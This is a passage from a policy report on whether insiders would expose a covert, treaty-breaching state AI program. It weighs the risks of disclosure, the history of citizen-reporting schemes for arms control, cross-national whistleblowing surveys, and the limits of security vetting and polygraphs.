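Suppose the engineer believes the manager's claim that the rival has a secret program too. The engineer gives their own state a 70 percent chance of finishing first. The risk of catastrophe is 0.2 if it does and 0.4 if the rival does, because the engineer thinks that the rival would take less care. If the engineer stays silent, the overall risk is:

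0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26

Disclosure has some chance, *e*, of halting both programs, which would leave a risk of 0.05. If it fails to halt them, the scandal slows the engineer's own state, whose chance of finishing first falls to 40 percent. The risk is then:

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.32

The overall risk after disclosure is therefore 0.05*e* + 0.32(1 − *e*), or 0.32 − 0.27*e*. This is lower than 0.26 only if *e* exceeds about 0.22. An engineer who thinks disclosure has a 10 percent chance of halting both programs should stay silent, and one who puts the chance at 30 percent should speak, even though they agree about the dangers of AI.

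The threshold changes a great deal with the engineer's beliefs about the rival.

| What the engineer believes | Risk after silence | Risk if disclosure fails | Disclosure lowers the risk if *e* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.26 | 0.32 | 22% |
| Both builders are equally dangerous (0.3 each) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0% |
| The rival is far more dangerous (0.8) | 0.38 | 0.56 | 35% |
| The rival is complying and will continue to | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% |
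| The rival is complying but will start a program if disclosure fails | 0.20 | 0.26 | 29% |

#### Is one's own side safer?

If both builders are equally dangerous, it doesn't matter who finishes first, and any chance of halting the race favors disclosure. The case for silence therefore depends on believing that one's own side is safer. Engineers in the rival's program may believe the same about their side, and they can't all be right. If the true risk is 0.3 for both builders, two loyal engineers could each stay silent to protect the world from the other's country, and their silence would leave the risk at 0.3.

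Insiders have some evidence about their own side. A researcher who watches managers skip safety tests to save time might raise their risk estimate for their own state from 0.2 to 0.4, which would eliminate the gap with the rival. Secrecy may also make a program less safe, since outside experts cannot check its work.

#### Would disclosure stop the race?

The example assumes that disclosure halts both programs or neither. The manager probably fears that it would halt only their own country's. The rival would then finish alone, with a risk of 0.4, well above the example's overall risk of 0.26 from silence.

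Suppose disclosure has a 40 percent chance of halting both programs, a 30 percent chance of halting only the engineer's, and a 30 percent chance of halting neither. The overall risk is then about 0.24, slightly lower than if the engineer stays silent. If the chance of halting both is instead 30 percent and the chance of halting only the engineer's is 40 percent, the risk rises to 0.27, slightly higher than with silence. An insider in an open country, where inspectors can easily enter and journalists can follow up, has particular reason to worry that disclosure would halt only their own country's program.

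A credible inspectorate would help most by responding to a report from one state with closer checks on both. This would make a one-sided halt less likely and raise the chance of stopping the race altogether. In the original example, raising *e* from 10 to 50 percent reduces the risk after disclosure from 0.29 to 0.19. Insiders would have to know about this policy before deciding whether to disclose, and believe that the inspectorate could enforce it against a powerful state.

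Proof that the rival is complying would undermine the defensive argument more directly, because stopping the engineer's state cannot hand victory to anyone else if no other state is racing. But if the disclosure failed, the law-abiding rival would still learn that its partner had cheated (last row of the table), and the experiments on reciprocity suggest that many of the rival's citizens might then support a program of their own. The inspectorate would therefore have to persuade the rival to wait while it dealt with the breach.

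Such proof would not convince everyone, just as the American sites that persuaded Ken Alibek did not persuade the military officers on the same trip. Inspectors could publish their findings in enough detail for engineers to judge them, but a determined manager can always say the real program is somewhere else.

#### What the example leaves out

Nobody calculates this precisely, and the engineer would be guessing at every number. The example also ignores what would happen to the engineer. Someone might accept that disclosure would lower the risk from 0.26 to 0.24 and still refuse to spend ten years in prison, and put their family through it, for a benefit spread over billions of people.

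It also treats catastrophe as the only bad result, although many people would hate to see the rival dominate the world even if nobody died. If the engineer counts a rival victory as an extra loss, a quarter as bad as the 0.4 risk of catastrophe that comes with it, the threshold for *e* rises from 22 to 27 percent.

An insider's sense of duty can outweigh the likely consequences, whether it favors silence or disclosure. One engineer might feel bound by a promise to keep secrets, however dangerous the program is. Another might think that a state must keep its treaties and that hiding a breach from inspectors is wrong, even if exposing it would probably achieve nothing.

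## Does willingness to report one's own government differ between countries?

Willingness to report almost certainly differs between countries, but nobody knows by how much. The one large international survey on the question dates from 1958 and covered only democracies. The difference matters because a treaty between rivals depends on insiders in both states. If engineers in one country are far more likely to report than engineers in the other, the inspectorate will catch the first country's cheating more often, and that country will think the treaty unfair.

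### Inspection by the people

Leo Szilard, the physicist behind the 1945 petition, suggested as early as 1946 that citizens could help check compliance with arms treaties. In the late 1950s, Lewis Bohn of RAND and Columbia professor Seymour Melman separately worked out a plan that became known as "inspection by the people." Citizens would report their own government's violations to an international authority, and the treaty would protect those who did.

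*Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) argued that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate a major country and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of labor, an effort that a single defector could reveal. This reasoning relies on a large workforce, so it is weaker for a covert AI program, which might need a few hundred people, or forty in the hypothetical case.

Supporters proposed many ways to get people to report. Melman wanted the inspectorate to have its own radio and television time, and to mail itself test letters from all over the country to detect tampering. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung wanted to put a free radio transmitter in every household, tuned to the inspectorate's wavelength. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted clauses that obliged anyone with information to report it, offered rewards and asylum, and forbade governments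 to punish those who reported. Szilard proposed a tax-free reward of $1 million, which the accused government would pay and get back if the information proved false. Szilard (1961), in *On Disarmament*, thought that inspection looked insoluble only because people wrongly tried to imagine a foolproof treaty.

A decade later, interest had faded. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, reexamined the idea and set out four conditions for it to work:

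- Enough people are willing to report.
- They have a secure way to reach the authority.
- They learn of violations and recognize them.
- The authority can tell true reports from false ones.

Portnoy expected willingness to be the hardest condition to meet, and he doubted that a law against staying silent would help much. He warned that people who face contradictory government policies will probably do nothing, especially if changed circumstances seem to justify the violation. He offered no data, but this describes the engineer's position well. The treaty, and perhaps domestic law, requires the engineer to report, while the manager says the rival's cheating justifies the violation. The engineer can avoid openly defying either by doing nothing.

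His own remedy was to persuade people that the treaty served their country. Portnoy cites a 1968 study by R. D. Burns of arms treaties between the world wars, which found that states often violated agreements imposed on them and mostly kept those they had negotiated freely. Melman similarly observed that the people who secretly made arms in Weimar Germany and in Palestine could draw on strong ideological support from much of the population. Willingness to report may therefore depend on the treaty as well as the country. If a state accepts limits on AI only under threat, its engineers may regard the limits as foreign and the covert program as legitimate.

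Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, revived the idea after the Cold War under the name "societal verification." In *Societal Verification* (1993), he argued that technical inspection that is 90 to 95 percent effective is good enough for ordinary weapons but not for a ban on nuclear ones, because a state with even a few hidden bombs could blackmail the rest. He wanted the treaty to require each country to make reporting violations to the international authority a legal right and duty, so that it would no longer be treason.

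Rotblat also wanted scientists to watch their own fields. They could keep a register of specialists and note who changed jobs or stopped publishing, and which projects hired more young researchers than their declared purpose required. AI researchers could do much the same, though a gap in publications would be weaker evidence because many of them already do confidential work for companies.

States have shown little enthusiasm for treaty provisions to protect citizens who report violations. According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton workshop, supporters proposed a "Rotblat clause" on reporting and the protection of citizens during negotiations on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but negotiators did not agree to it. Ibrahim (2013) raised the possibility of a separate UN-negotiated treaty on societal verification and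 the protection of those who take part.

### What people in six countries said in 1958

In March 1958 Gallup's American institute, its foreign affiliates and a Japanese newspaper asked 3,629 people three questions. The first was whether they favored a worldwide organization that would regularly inspect countries to make sure no nation was making nuclear bombs or missiles. The second was whether everyone should have a duty to report secret attempts to make them. The third was whether they would personally tell the organization's local office if they knew that someone in their country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons. The sociologist William Evan analyzed the answers in a chapter of Melman's book.

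| | People | Favored inspection | Favored a duty to report | Would report | Yes to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% | 56% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% | 71% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% | 44% |

Evan had expected support to fall as the questions described more demanding commitments. It fell in four countries but rose in the United States. Some Americans opposed the inspection organization because they did not trust the Russians, yet many of those who said they would report explained that citizens should obey the law. They seem to have been thinking more about legal duty than loyalty to a world body. If so, their answers might change when their own government insists that the law requires secrecy.

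Evan attributed the differences between countries largely to their experience of the Second World War and their military position in 1958. Japan and West Germany, which had lost the war, were the most favorable overall, and Britain, a victor with its own nuclear weapons, was the least. In every country, the people most worried about a nuclear war were also the most willing to report. The countries' rankings by worry and by support were similar, but with only six countries, a match that close would occur by chance about one time in ten.

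#### Scientists, engineers and veterans

Scientists and engineers would be the most likely to recognize a violation, and 84 percent of them said they would report one, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. Rotblat called them the key group for citizen reporting. But the survey included only 51 of them across all six countries, and Evan pooled their answers. The gap is probably not just chance, but it could partly reflect where they lived. If most of them were American, for example, it would be fairer to compare them with all Americans, 80 percent of whom said they would report a violation.

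Evan also put the questions to two groups in New York City that he expected to disagree: 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which had campaigned for international control of nuclear weapons, and 76 members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organization. In the scientists' group, 84 percent said they would report a violation, compared with 59 percent of the Legion members. The Legion figure was still higher than the British public's, and the gap between the two groups was smaller than the gap between Japan and Britain. Nationality can apparently matter as much as politics, at least for what people tell an interviewer.

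#### How far to trust the poll

Some of the samples were unrepresentative. The Indian sample covered two states and Delhi, and only 61 of its 250 respondents were women. In that sample, 69 percent of men and 44 percent of women said they would report, so a balanced sample might have given about 57 percent rather than 63. In Japan, 43 percent of respondents were college graduates. Men and women gave similar answers in the United States and Britain, but not in the other four countries. Rotblat was therefore too generous in writing that the samples matched each population by sex and age and that men and women answered alike.

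A larger problem is the poll's omissions, all of which probably raised the figures. Portnoy pointed out that nobody knows how many people took "someone" to include their own government. A respondent who pictured a criminal gang building a bomb in a warehouse was answering a much easier question than the one the engineer faces. Interviewers did not suggest that a rival was cheating or that the person reporting might go to prison, and the poll covered no dictatorships.

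Melman knew that poll answers do not predict behavior, but argued that there would still be massive support even if only half of those who said yes acted. Studies of whistleblowing have found a gap between intention and action, which suggests that half is optimistic. Still, the inspectorate needs very few reports. If each of the forty people who know about the hypothetical data center had a 5 percent chance of reporting, independently of the others, there would be an 87 percent chance of at least one report. A poll in which most people say yes cannot show whether each person's real chance of reporting is 5 percent or a hundredth of that.

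Galtung ran a similar survey in Norway, another democracy, in 1964 and later reprinted it in *Essays in Peace Research*. According to Portnoy, an overwhelming share of Norwegians favored inspection by the people and were willing to take part. Rotblat urged researchers to repeat the poll in the former Soviet Union and in countries with nuclear ambitions, but nobody seems to have done so. A new version could name the respondents' own government as the violator and tell a randomly chosen half of them that a rival was already cheating. Comparing the two halves would show how much being told that a rival is cheating reduces willingness to report in each country.

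### Modern comparisons

Recent comparisons of whistleblowing between countries cover wrongdoing in companies. Many whistleblowing studies survey students or the staff of a few firms, and Oelrich questions whether their results hold across cultures. These studies are better evidence of how people prefer to report wrongdoing than of how many would expose a state secret.

Park, Blenkinsopp and colleagues, in *Cultural orientation and attitudes towards different forms of whistleblowing*, surveyed 759 university students in South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom in 2006. The students read about a man who discovers that his company's sales department has evaded taxes, then rated ways he might report it from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 5 (strongly approve).

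| Way of reporting | South Korea | Turkey | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | 3.49 | 3.69 | 3.97 |
| Outside the company | 2.53 | 2.85 | 2.38 |
| Under his own name | 2.66 | 2.94 | 2.87 |
| Anonymously | 3.23 | 2.98 | 2.99 |

Students in all three countries leaned against outside reporting, the only kind that would reach an inspectorate. British students were the most negative, and the British had also been the least willing to report in 1958. But students' judgments of a tax case almost half a century later are weak evidence of a lasting national trait.

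Anonymity mattered much more to the South Koreans than to the others. This is a problem for Rotblat's plan, in which the authority would disregard every anonymous report to guard against hoaxes. That rule could discourage many more people in one country than in another. An inspectorate could instead accept anonymous reports that contain details it can check, such as the location of a building or the date chips arrived.

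#### Willingness and behavior in China and India

*Taking it outside* (Oelrich and Erlebach, 2021) surveyed 942 employees of private companies in China and India by telephone. As in Oelrich's three-country survey, people who had suspected a serious crime at work (about a third) said whether they had reported it, and the rest considered an imaginary case. Responses to the imaginary case did not differ significantly between the countries. Among people who had suspected a real crime, the Indians were significantly more likely to have reported it.

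This result is a reason for caution about the 1958 poll, because it suggests that people in two countries can answer a hypothetical question similarly but behave differently in practice. It does not prove that nationality explains the difference, since four-fifths of the Indian respondents were men, compared with fewer than half of the Chinese. The Indians also tended to work for larger companies, which were more likely to be listed on a stock exchange and to have reporting channels.

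Oelrich and Erlebach then looked at 451 people who were at least open to reporting and whose companies offered both inside and outside channels. Those who feared retaliation more were more likely to choose an outside channel, such as a regulator. After accounting for factors such as fear and company size, the analysis found no clear difference between Chinese and Indian respondents. Fear may keep some people silent but lead more determined ones to bypass their managers. In a covert program, such bypassing would help the inspectorate, unless insiders feared the inspectorate even more than their managers.

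### Culture, trust, punishment or frankness?

If a poll found engineers in one country much less willing to report than engineers in another, those in the first country might disapprove of informing on their own group, distrust the inspectorate, expect harsher punishment or be afraid to tell an interviewer the truth. An inspectorate would have to respond differently in each case.

Park and colleagues measured students' own values to test a common assumption among researchers, that people in collectivist societies, which put the group's goals ahead of the individual's, disapprove of whistleblowing because it disrupts the group. Nationality had much more effect than those values did, and the same value could have opposite effects in different countries. Students who prized self-reliance were more favorable to reporting under one's own name in Turkey but less favorable in the United Kingdom.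 In *The influence of country of origin and espoused national culture on whistleblowing*, a study of 432 accounting students in two countries, both country and personal values affected whom the students would tell about a supervisor's wrongdoing. Still, a label such as "collectivist" is not enough to infer that a country's engineers will keep quiet.

Park and colleagues suggest that laws and job markets may explain more. Japanese executives, for example, have often spent their whole careers at one company, so losing that job would hurt them far more than it would hurt someone who could easily find another. A government that controls most of the advanced AI work in its country could put its engineers in the same position.

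Americans tend to report more willingness to blow the whistle than Chinese, Taiwanese or Russian workers do, and less fear of retaliation. The two answers are linked, so the difference in willingness may be due more to fear of retaliation than to any difference in values.

The expected-cost model shows how this could happen. Suppose two engineers in different countries each have an expected gain of 15 from reporting, as in the earlier example. In the first engineer's country, the chance of detection is 20 percent and the penalty is equivalent to a loss of 50, so the expected cost is 10. In the second's, the chance is 40 percent and the loss is 200, so the expected cost is 80. The first engineer reports and the second does not, although they hold the same views about right and wrong. The numbers are invented, but researchers who surveyed only willingness to report would record the result as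 a difference between cultures.

People may also distrust the recipient because they see it as an instrument of the rival. The Princeton workshop report observes that the independent groups that study satellite images for signs of nuclear activity are mostly in the United States and Western Europe, and that they tend to look at countries those governments already worry about. It warns that one-sided pressure for openness can undermine trust elsewhere. An AI inspectorate that drew most of its staff and money from one bloc would probably receive fewer reports from the other. Recruiting inspectors from many countries is one of the few remedies entirely within the treaty's control. Melman also recommended it, on the grounds that people from a different culture are harder to fool with an appearance of normality.

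Melman doubted that a poll in the Soviet sphere would mean much. Polling assumes that people can form their own political opinions and dissent without serious reprisal, and he thought this was true there only to a limited degree. Portnoy saw no reason to assume that Soviet scientists would be less willing to report than Western ones, but he had no data on them. Fear could lead some people to hide their willingness to report, while others might claim to support inspection because their government officially did.

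A list experiment could reduce this problem. Researchers show one randomly chosen group three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I would tell foreign inspectors if my government broke the treaty." If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 1.8, about 20 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has revealed their answer to it. Political scientists have used the method in China and Russia to measure support for the government. Its estimates are imprecise, so it needs large samples. A government could also forbid the question.

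### Reporting in China

China already encourages people to report many kinds of wrongdoing. Oelrich and Erlebach describe a patchwork of laws under which an employer that retaliates can be fined and a court can order it to reinstate the employee. Rules issued in 2014 let whistleblowers check the status of their reports and ask prosecutors for protection and rewards. Listed companies must have a reporting system, and some authorities pay for tips about taxes, food and medicines.

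But these channels serve the state, or companies under its supervision. The state also pays people to report suspected spies. In 2017 Beijing authorities offered up to 500,000 yuan, then worth over $70,000, for information about foreign espionage. In 2022 the Ministry of State Security issued national rules, with rewards of more than 100,000 yuan for the most valuable tips.

These rewards would endanger an engineer in a Chinese covert program in a way that Szilard's million dollars was not designed to address. A colleague who noticed the engineer's unexplained visit to the inspectorate's office could report it as espionage, collect a reward and believe that doing so was patriotic. The more the state has taught people to watch for foreign spies, the fewer colleagues the engineer could safely confide in. Unless China changed its rules to exempt contact with the inspectorate, its rewards for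 informants would protect the program.

In China, even a private warning to colleagues can get someone into trouble. In December 2019, Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned other doctors in a private chat group about an illness resembling SARS, which turned out to be COVID-19. HKS Student Policy Review's *Whistleblower Protections and International Law* recounts that the authorities silenced him, though he had not contacted a foreign government or an international body. After Li died of the disease, many Chinese people mourned him openly, and the police withdrew their reprimand. The public mourning is evidence against the idea that Chinese culture simply condemns whistleblowers, although Li had warned of a threat to ordinary people, not revealed a weapon meant to defend them.

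A Chinese engineer's choice might also depend on who ordered the breach. The existing domestic reporting channels might work if a company or a provincial government had hidden the program from Beijing, but not if the central leadership had ordered it. In that case, Chinese insiders would have fewer places to turn than insiders in a democracy, because no independent court, opposition party or free press could take up the case.

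### Would citizen reporting expose open societies more?

Willingness to report probably does differ between countries. If each insider had a 1 percent chance of reporting in an open country and a 0.1 percent chance in a closed one, then with 40 insiders each, the open country would face a 33 percent chance of exposure and the closed country about 4 percent. The closed country could employ 400 insiders before its risk reached 33 percent. These figures are illustrative, but a gap of this kind is why a democratic government might suspect that citizen reporting would help its rival.

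The open country would probably also receive more false reports, since its people could send them without fear. Portnoy worried that honest mistakes and deliberate hoaxes would flood the authority, and he looked to the European Commission on Human Rights for a model. The commission had received about 4,600 complaints since 1953 and had rejected some 95 percent without asking the accused government to comment. He proposed a similar filter for arms control, in which the authority would pass each report to the rival state to check against its own intelligence. That might filter reports well, but it would make every whistleblower an informant for the rival state, so an AI inspectorate would do better to employ its own analysts.

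Some writers of the period expected the opposite imbalance. Portnoy cites the argument that the autocratic Soviet system would produce more reporters than the West because more people would have reason to resent it. He adds that Soviet citizens were used to taking part in law enforcement, and that idealistic scientists everywhere tend to follow their own rules. In 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would agree to turn whole populations into an inspection force. Khrushchev said he was ready to sign such a proposal "at any time," but this did not commit him to anything because no such treaty was under consideration.

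The Soviet biological weapons program is strong evidence against this optimism, because it had no known defector until Pasechnik. But its staff had no legal right to report and no inspectorate to report to, so the program was not a test of what Melman and Rotblat proposed.

Rotblat conceded the common view that citizen reporting would not work well in dictatorships, but he thought it needed a closer look. Using Iraq under Saddam Hussein as his example, he imagined a future in which most nations had agreed to abolish nuclear weapons. If Iraq refused to join, other states would treat the refusal as a sign that it wanted such weapons and respond with sanctions and strict import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory and a law that made reporting a duty. Citizens would then find it easier to report, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start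 an investigation.

This reply is only partly convincing. A dictatorship could join, pass the law and put cameras outside the monitoring office. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and still ran undeclared nuclear activities for years, mostly in places that inspectors did not routinely visit. Rotblat could fairly answer that the treaty did not require Iraqi citizens to report violations or give them a protected way to do so. But he also admitted that inspectors would have to be much more vigilant in undemocratic countries, which means that citizen reporting would help least in the countries that most needed it.

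Portnoy accepted the imbalance and proposed relying on different evidence in each country. Under his proposed agreement on multiple-warhead missiles, the main assurance of American compliance would be the openness of American society, while the main assurance of Soviet compliance would be a ban on missile tests, which the United States could verify from outside. Reports from citizens would supplement both. An AI treaty could likewise rely more on chip monitoring and site inspections in a closed state, although that state might call unequal inspections unfair.

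The treaty could also treat interference with reporting as a separate violation. Melman's test letters worked on this principle, because a missing letter would alert the inspectorate even if no citizen had written to it. The compulsory staff visits that Baker and colleagues propose could also expose interference today, because inspectors might notice if a state kept its engineers at home or arrested them afterwards. A closed state could still frighten its engineers into lying during the visits, but keeping them away from the inspectorate would give the other side grounds to investigate.

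## Can security vetting screen out people who would disclose?

A state has less need to frighten its engineers if it can hire people who would stay silent anyway. Vetting, which checks a person's background, loyalty and conduct before and during secret work, probably cannot identify the people who would expose a covert AI program, because most of them would have done nothing suspicious by the time they applied. But many people who object to secret work never apply for it, and compartmentation keeps many of those who do apply from recognizing a breach. Together with vetting, objectors' reluctance to apply and compartmentation could make disclosure much less likely, but the program would lose many talented people.

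### How does the US government decide whom to trust?

The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) apply to almost everyone who needs access to US secrets, including contractors. (The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence.) Investigators gather information about an applicant's life, and officials called adjudicators weigh it under 13 headings. They have to consider the whole person, including favorable facts, but must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. These are six of the headings:

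| Heading | What can count against an applicant | What can offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Allegiance | Support for espionage, sabotage or illegal attempts to influence the government | A brief involvement out of curiosity |
| Foreign influence | Relatives, friends or property abroad that a foreign state could exploit | Deep, long-standing ties to the United States |
| Personal conduct | Lying on a security form, or releasing an employer's confidential information | Correcting the lie before anyone confronts the applicant |
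| Finances | Unpaid debts, or wealth with no known legal source | A job loss or illness that the applicant handled responsibly |
| Protected information | Viewing secrets that the person's own task does not require | Poor training or unclear instructions |
| Outside activities | Work, even unpaid, for a group that analyzes defense, foreign affairs or protected technology | Quitting after learning of the conflict |

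Adjudicators look for signs of disloyalty because, according to the guidelines, there is "no positive test for allegiance." Applicants who refuse to cooperate, for example by skipping an interview or a required polygraph (lie detector) test, normally do not get a clearance.

Checks continue after hiring. The Defense Department used to repeat them only every five to ten years for its roughly 4 million clearance holders, according to Federal Times. It now uses an automated system run by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The system searches criminal, terrorism and financial databases as well as public records, and when a search produces an alert, staff investigate and decide whether the person keeps the clearance, according to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* also lists travel and credit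 reports as sources, and describes an arrest that followed an alert eight years before the person's next scheduled check. By January 2025 the system covered all workers in national security-sensitive positions, according to Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DCSA says* (2025).

This system would probably alert officials if the hypothetical engineer went bankrupt or flew abroad, but it would not detect a change of mind.

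### Who turns the work down?

Much of the screening happens before vetting begins, when people who object to the work choose not to do it. In the 2019 survey of AI researchers, most of those who opposed a military use of AI said they would avoid working on it. The few Google employees who resigned over military contracts also removed themselves from any future secret project there.

Self-selection can screen people out as effectively as a formal test. Suppose that 50 of a country's 1,000 qualified engineers would expose a treaty breach if they found one. If 10 percent of those 50 would accept secret defense work, compared with 40 percent of the other 950, the state can recruit from 385 people, of whom 5 would disclose. Their share falls from 5 percent to 1.3 percent before any vetting. The numbers are invented, but it is plausible that people who would disclose are less willing to take such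 work.

A covert program has trouble making full use of this effect because it can't tell applicants what they are applying for. Ken Alibek, for example, heard about the biological weapons treaty from a KGB officer only after he had joined the Soviet program. Applicants are choosing secret defense work in general, and some who are glad to do it may be appalled to discover that the program violates a treaty. By then they know the secret, and they will still know it if they resign.

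### What can the rest recognize?

Compartmentation makes it harder for those who stay to confirm a suspicion. Under the US guidelines, a person can lose their clearance just for looking at information beyond their "need to know". An engineer who opened another team's files to confirm a suspicion about the chip traffic would break a rule, and the computer system would probably record it. The engineer could either report a weak suspicion or gather better proof and risk detection before reporting anything.

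Leading AI companies already divide their staff in this way. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays Financial Times reporting that OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. At Meta, other employees cannot enter the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. The companies are protecting themselves against espionage, but a state that took over such a building would inherit the barriers. The barriers probably also slow research, since staff can't correct work they can't see.

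### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even an accurate test performs badly when used to find something very rare. This is the base-rate problem, and the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates it with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of whom are spies. The council, which advises the US government on science, gave its imaginary polygraph an accuracy of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It thought real polygraph screening could not be that accurate. Examiners can set the test to catch most spies or to produce few false alarms.

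| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Few false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

On the first setting, the test wrongly fails 16 percent of loyal employees. Because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, someone who fails has only about a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy. On the other setting, that chance rises to about 1 in 20, but the test misses eight of the ten spies. It still classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly, mostly because spies are so rare.

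The council concluded that polygraph screening was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on. No study had shown that the alternatives it listed, including background investigations and questionnaires, worked better. Congress had the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, revise its polygraph program in light of the report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). The current guidelines forbid officials to deny a clearance solely because of how an examiner reads the charts.

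Those criticisms carry less weight for a covert program. The council was judging a test for agencies that wanted to keep their loyal employees, whereas a state hiring in secret may not care how many loyal applicants it rejects. On the setting that catches most of the spies, the share of spies among those who pass falls from 10 in 10,000 to about 2.4 in 10,000, and the state would have to test about 360 people to fill 300 posts. Failing a polygraph is poor evidence against any one person, but the test could still work as a crude filter where replacements are easy to find.

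The test might also help through its reputation. The council thought that polygraph screening probably deters some people who would be security risks from applying, and leads others to confess, as long as they believe it works. It may also deter skilled and loyal people.

### Would vetting notice a conscientious objector?

A polygraph can at best detect that someone is hiding something. On the day of the test, the hypothetical engineer has never leaked a secret, has no plan to, and can truthfully say so. The National Research Council pointed out that screening applicants means inferring future behavior from past behavior that may be quite different. Project Slammer reported that many spies had not thought of spying until they held a position of trust. Someone who would object to a treaty breach has even less to conceal, because the breach that would provoke them may not have happened yet.

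An engineer with no debts, no foreign relatives and no criminal record would do equally well in a background check whether or not they would expose the program. These checks are much better at detecting the common motives of spies, such as money and attachment to another country, than an objection to the work itself. Vetting might even favor people who are more likely to disclose. Adjudicators look for honesty, good judgment and respect for rules, and an engineer who takes rules seriously may also take a ratified treaty seriously. This effect could be small or absent, though, since personality traits have been poor predictors of reporting.

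Some of the guidelines would catch some objectors. Volunteering for an arms control group could count as a conflicting outside activity, and an applicant who had leaked a former employer's documents would have trouble explaining the leak. But the guidelines don't list signing a lawful petition as a concern.

A state could write its own rules and reject everyone who has publicly worried about AI. That would include the 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). But the base-rate problem applies here too. Rejecting everyone who signed the 2026 letter against Google's Pentagon deal, for example, would turn away more than 300 people for each one known to have resigned over the company's military contracts.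 Researchers who wanted secret work would also stop signing letters once they learned of the rule.

#### Cleared people who disclosed

Edward Snowden, Reality Winner and Matthew Diaz all had security clearances. None fits the profile of a debtor selling secrets, so their vetting may have worked as designed and still failed to detect that they might disclose secrets.

Vetting has also missed people it was designed to catch. *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019) describes Clyde Conrad, a US Army sergeant who looked after classified war plans and sold them to Hungarian intelligence for more than $1 million. Conrad bought lavish furniture, showed off gold coins and approached at least four Army coworkers about an illegal way to make money. None of the four reported it, and one later told investigators, "I just figured that Old Clyde had something going."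 Today's automated checks might detect the money sooner, but they can't replace a colleague who is willing to speak up. In a covert AI program, the same reluctance to inform on a colleague would work against the state when an engineer confides in a friend.

Another of Camp's cases suggests that officials can vet support staff too lightly. Elyesa Bazna, valet to the British ambassador in Turkey during the Second World War, photographed thousands of secret documents for Germany. By Bazna's account, the ambassador hired him after a short interview, even though an earlier employer at the German embassy had dismissed him on suspicion of spying. When a leak was discovered, the ambassador thought Bazna too stupid to be responsible. A covert AI program that investigated its scientists thoroughly and its electricians casually would make a similar mistake, because an electrician can see how much power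 a data center uses.

These cases don't show that vetting is useless, because its failures become public but nobody can count the people denied clearance who would otherwise have disclosed.

### The arithmetic of a single disclosure

The inspectorate may need only one insider to talk. Vetting and self-selection lower each insider's chance of disclosing, and compartmentation lowers the number of people who know enough to disclose anything. If 300 insiders recognize the breach and decide independently, cutting each one's chance of disclosing from 1 percent to 0.1 percent lowers the chance that at least one discloses from 95 percent to 26 percent. Also cutting the number of insiders to 50 lowers that chance to 5 percent.

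The risk of exposure grows the longer the program runs. If each insider has a 0.1 percent chance of disclosing it each year, rather than over the program's whole life, 300 insiders have a 26 percent chance of exposing it in the first year and a 95 percent chance within ten. Even if each insider were ten times less likely to disclose, the chance of exposure within ten years would be 26 percent. But an AI program might achieve its aim in a year or two, so this growing risk would be less of an obstacle than it would be for a slow weapons program.

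These figures all assume that insiders decide independently. Suppose instead that there is a 50 percent chance that everyone accepts the official justification and nobody discloses. Otherwise, each of the 300 insiders has a 1 percent chance of disclosing, as before. The overall chance of exposure falls from 95 percent to 48 percent, and hiring more people could never raise it above 50 percent. Such a shared belief may partly explain why the Soviet biological weapons program stayed secret for so long despite its size.

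A few people who think for themselves would change this result a lot. If just two of the 300 ignore the official justification, and each has a 30 percent chance of disclosing, the overall chance of disclosure rises from 48 percent to about 74. They would barely affect a poll of the staff, since the other 298 would still react as a group. Average opinion among insiders is therefore a poor guide to whether a secret will hold. It matters more whether the program contains anyone unusual, and a screening test has the most trouble finding such people.

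Hiring only people who think alike would reduce the number of such exceptions, but they may also all lose faith in the justification at once, for example after an accident or after inspectors publish convincing evidence that the rival is complying. If that raised each person's chance of disclosing from 0.1 to 1 percent, the risk of exposure for a program of 300 people would rise from 26 to 95 percent.

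### Vetting and travel limits in AI

The US government has begun to offer AI companies help with vetting. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, known as NSPM-11, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced models, and personnel vetting was among the kinds of help it listed. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes checks that grow stricter with a person's access:

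- Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and of government watch lists.
- People who use unreleased models, or test whether models can help build weapons, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts.
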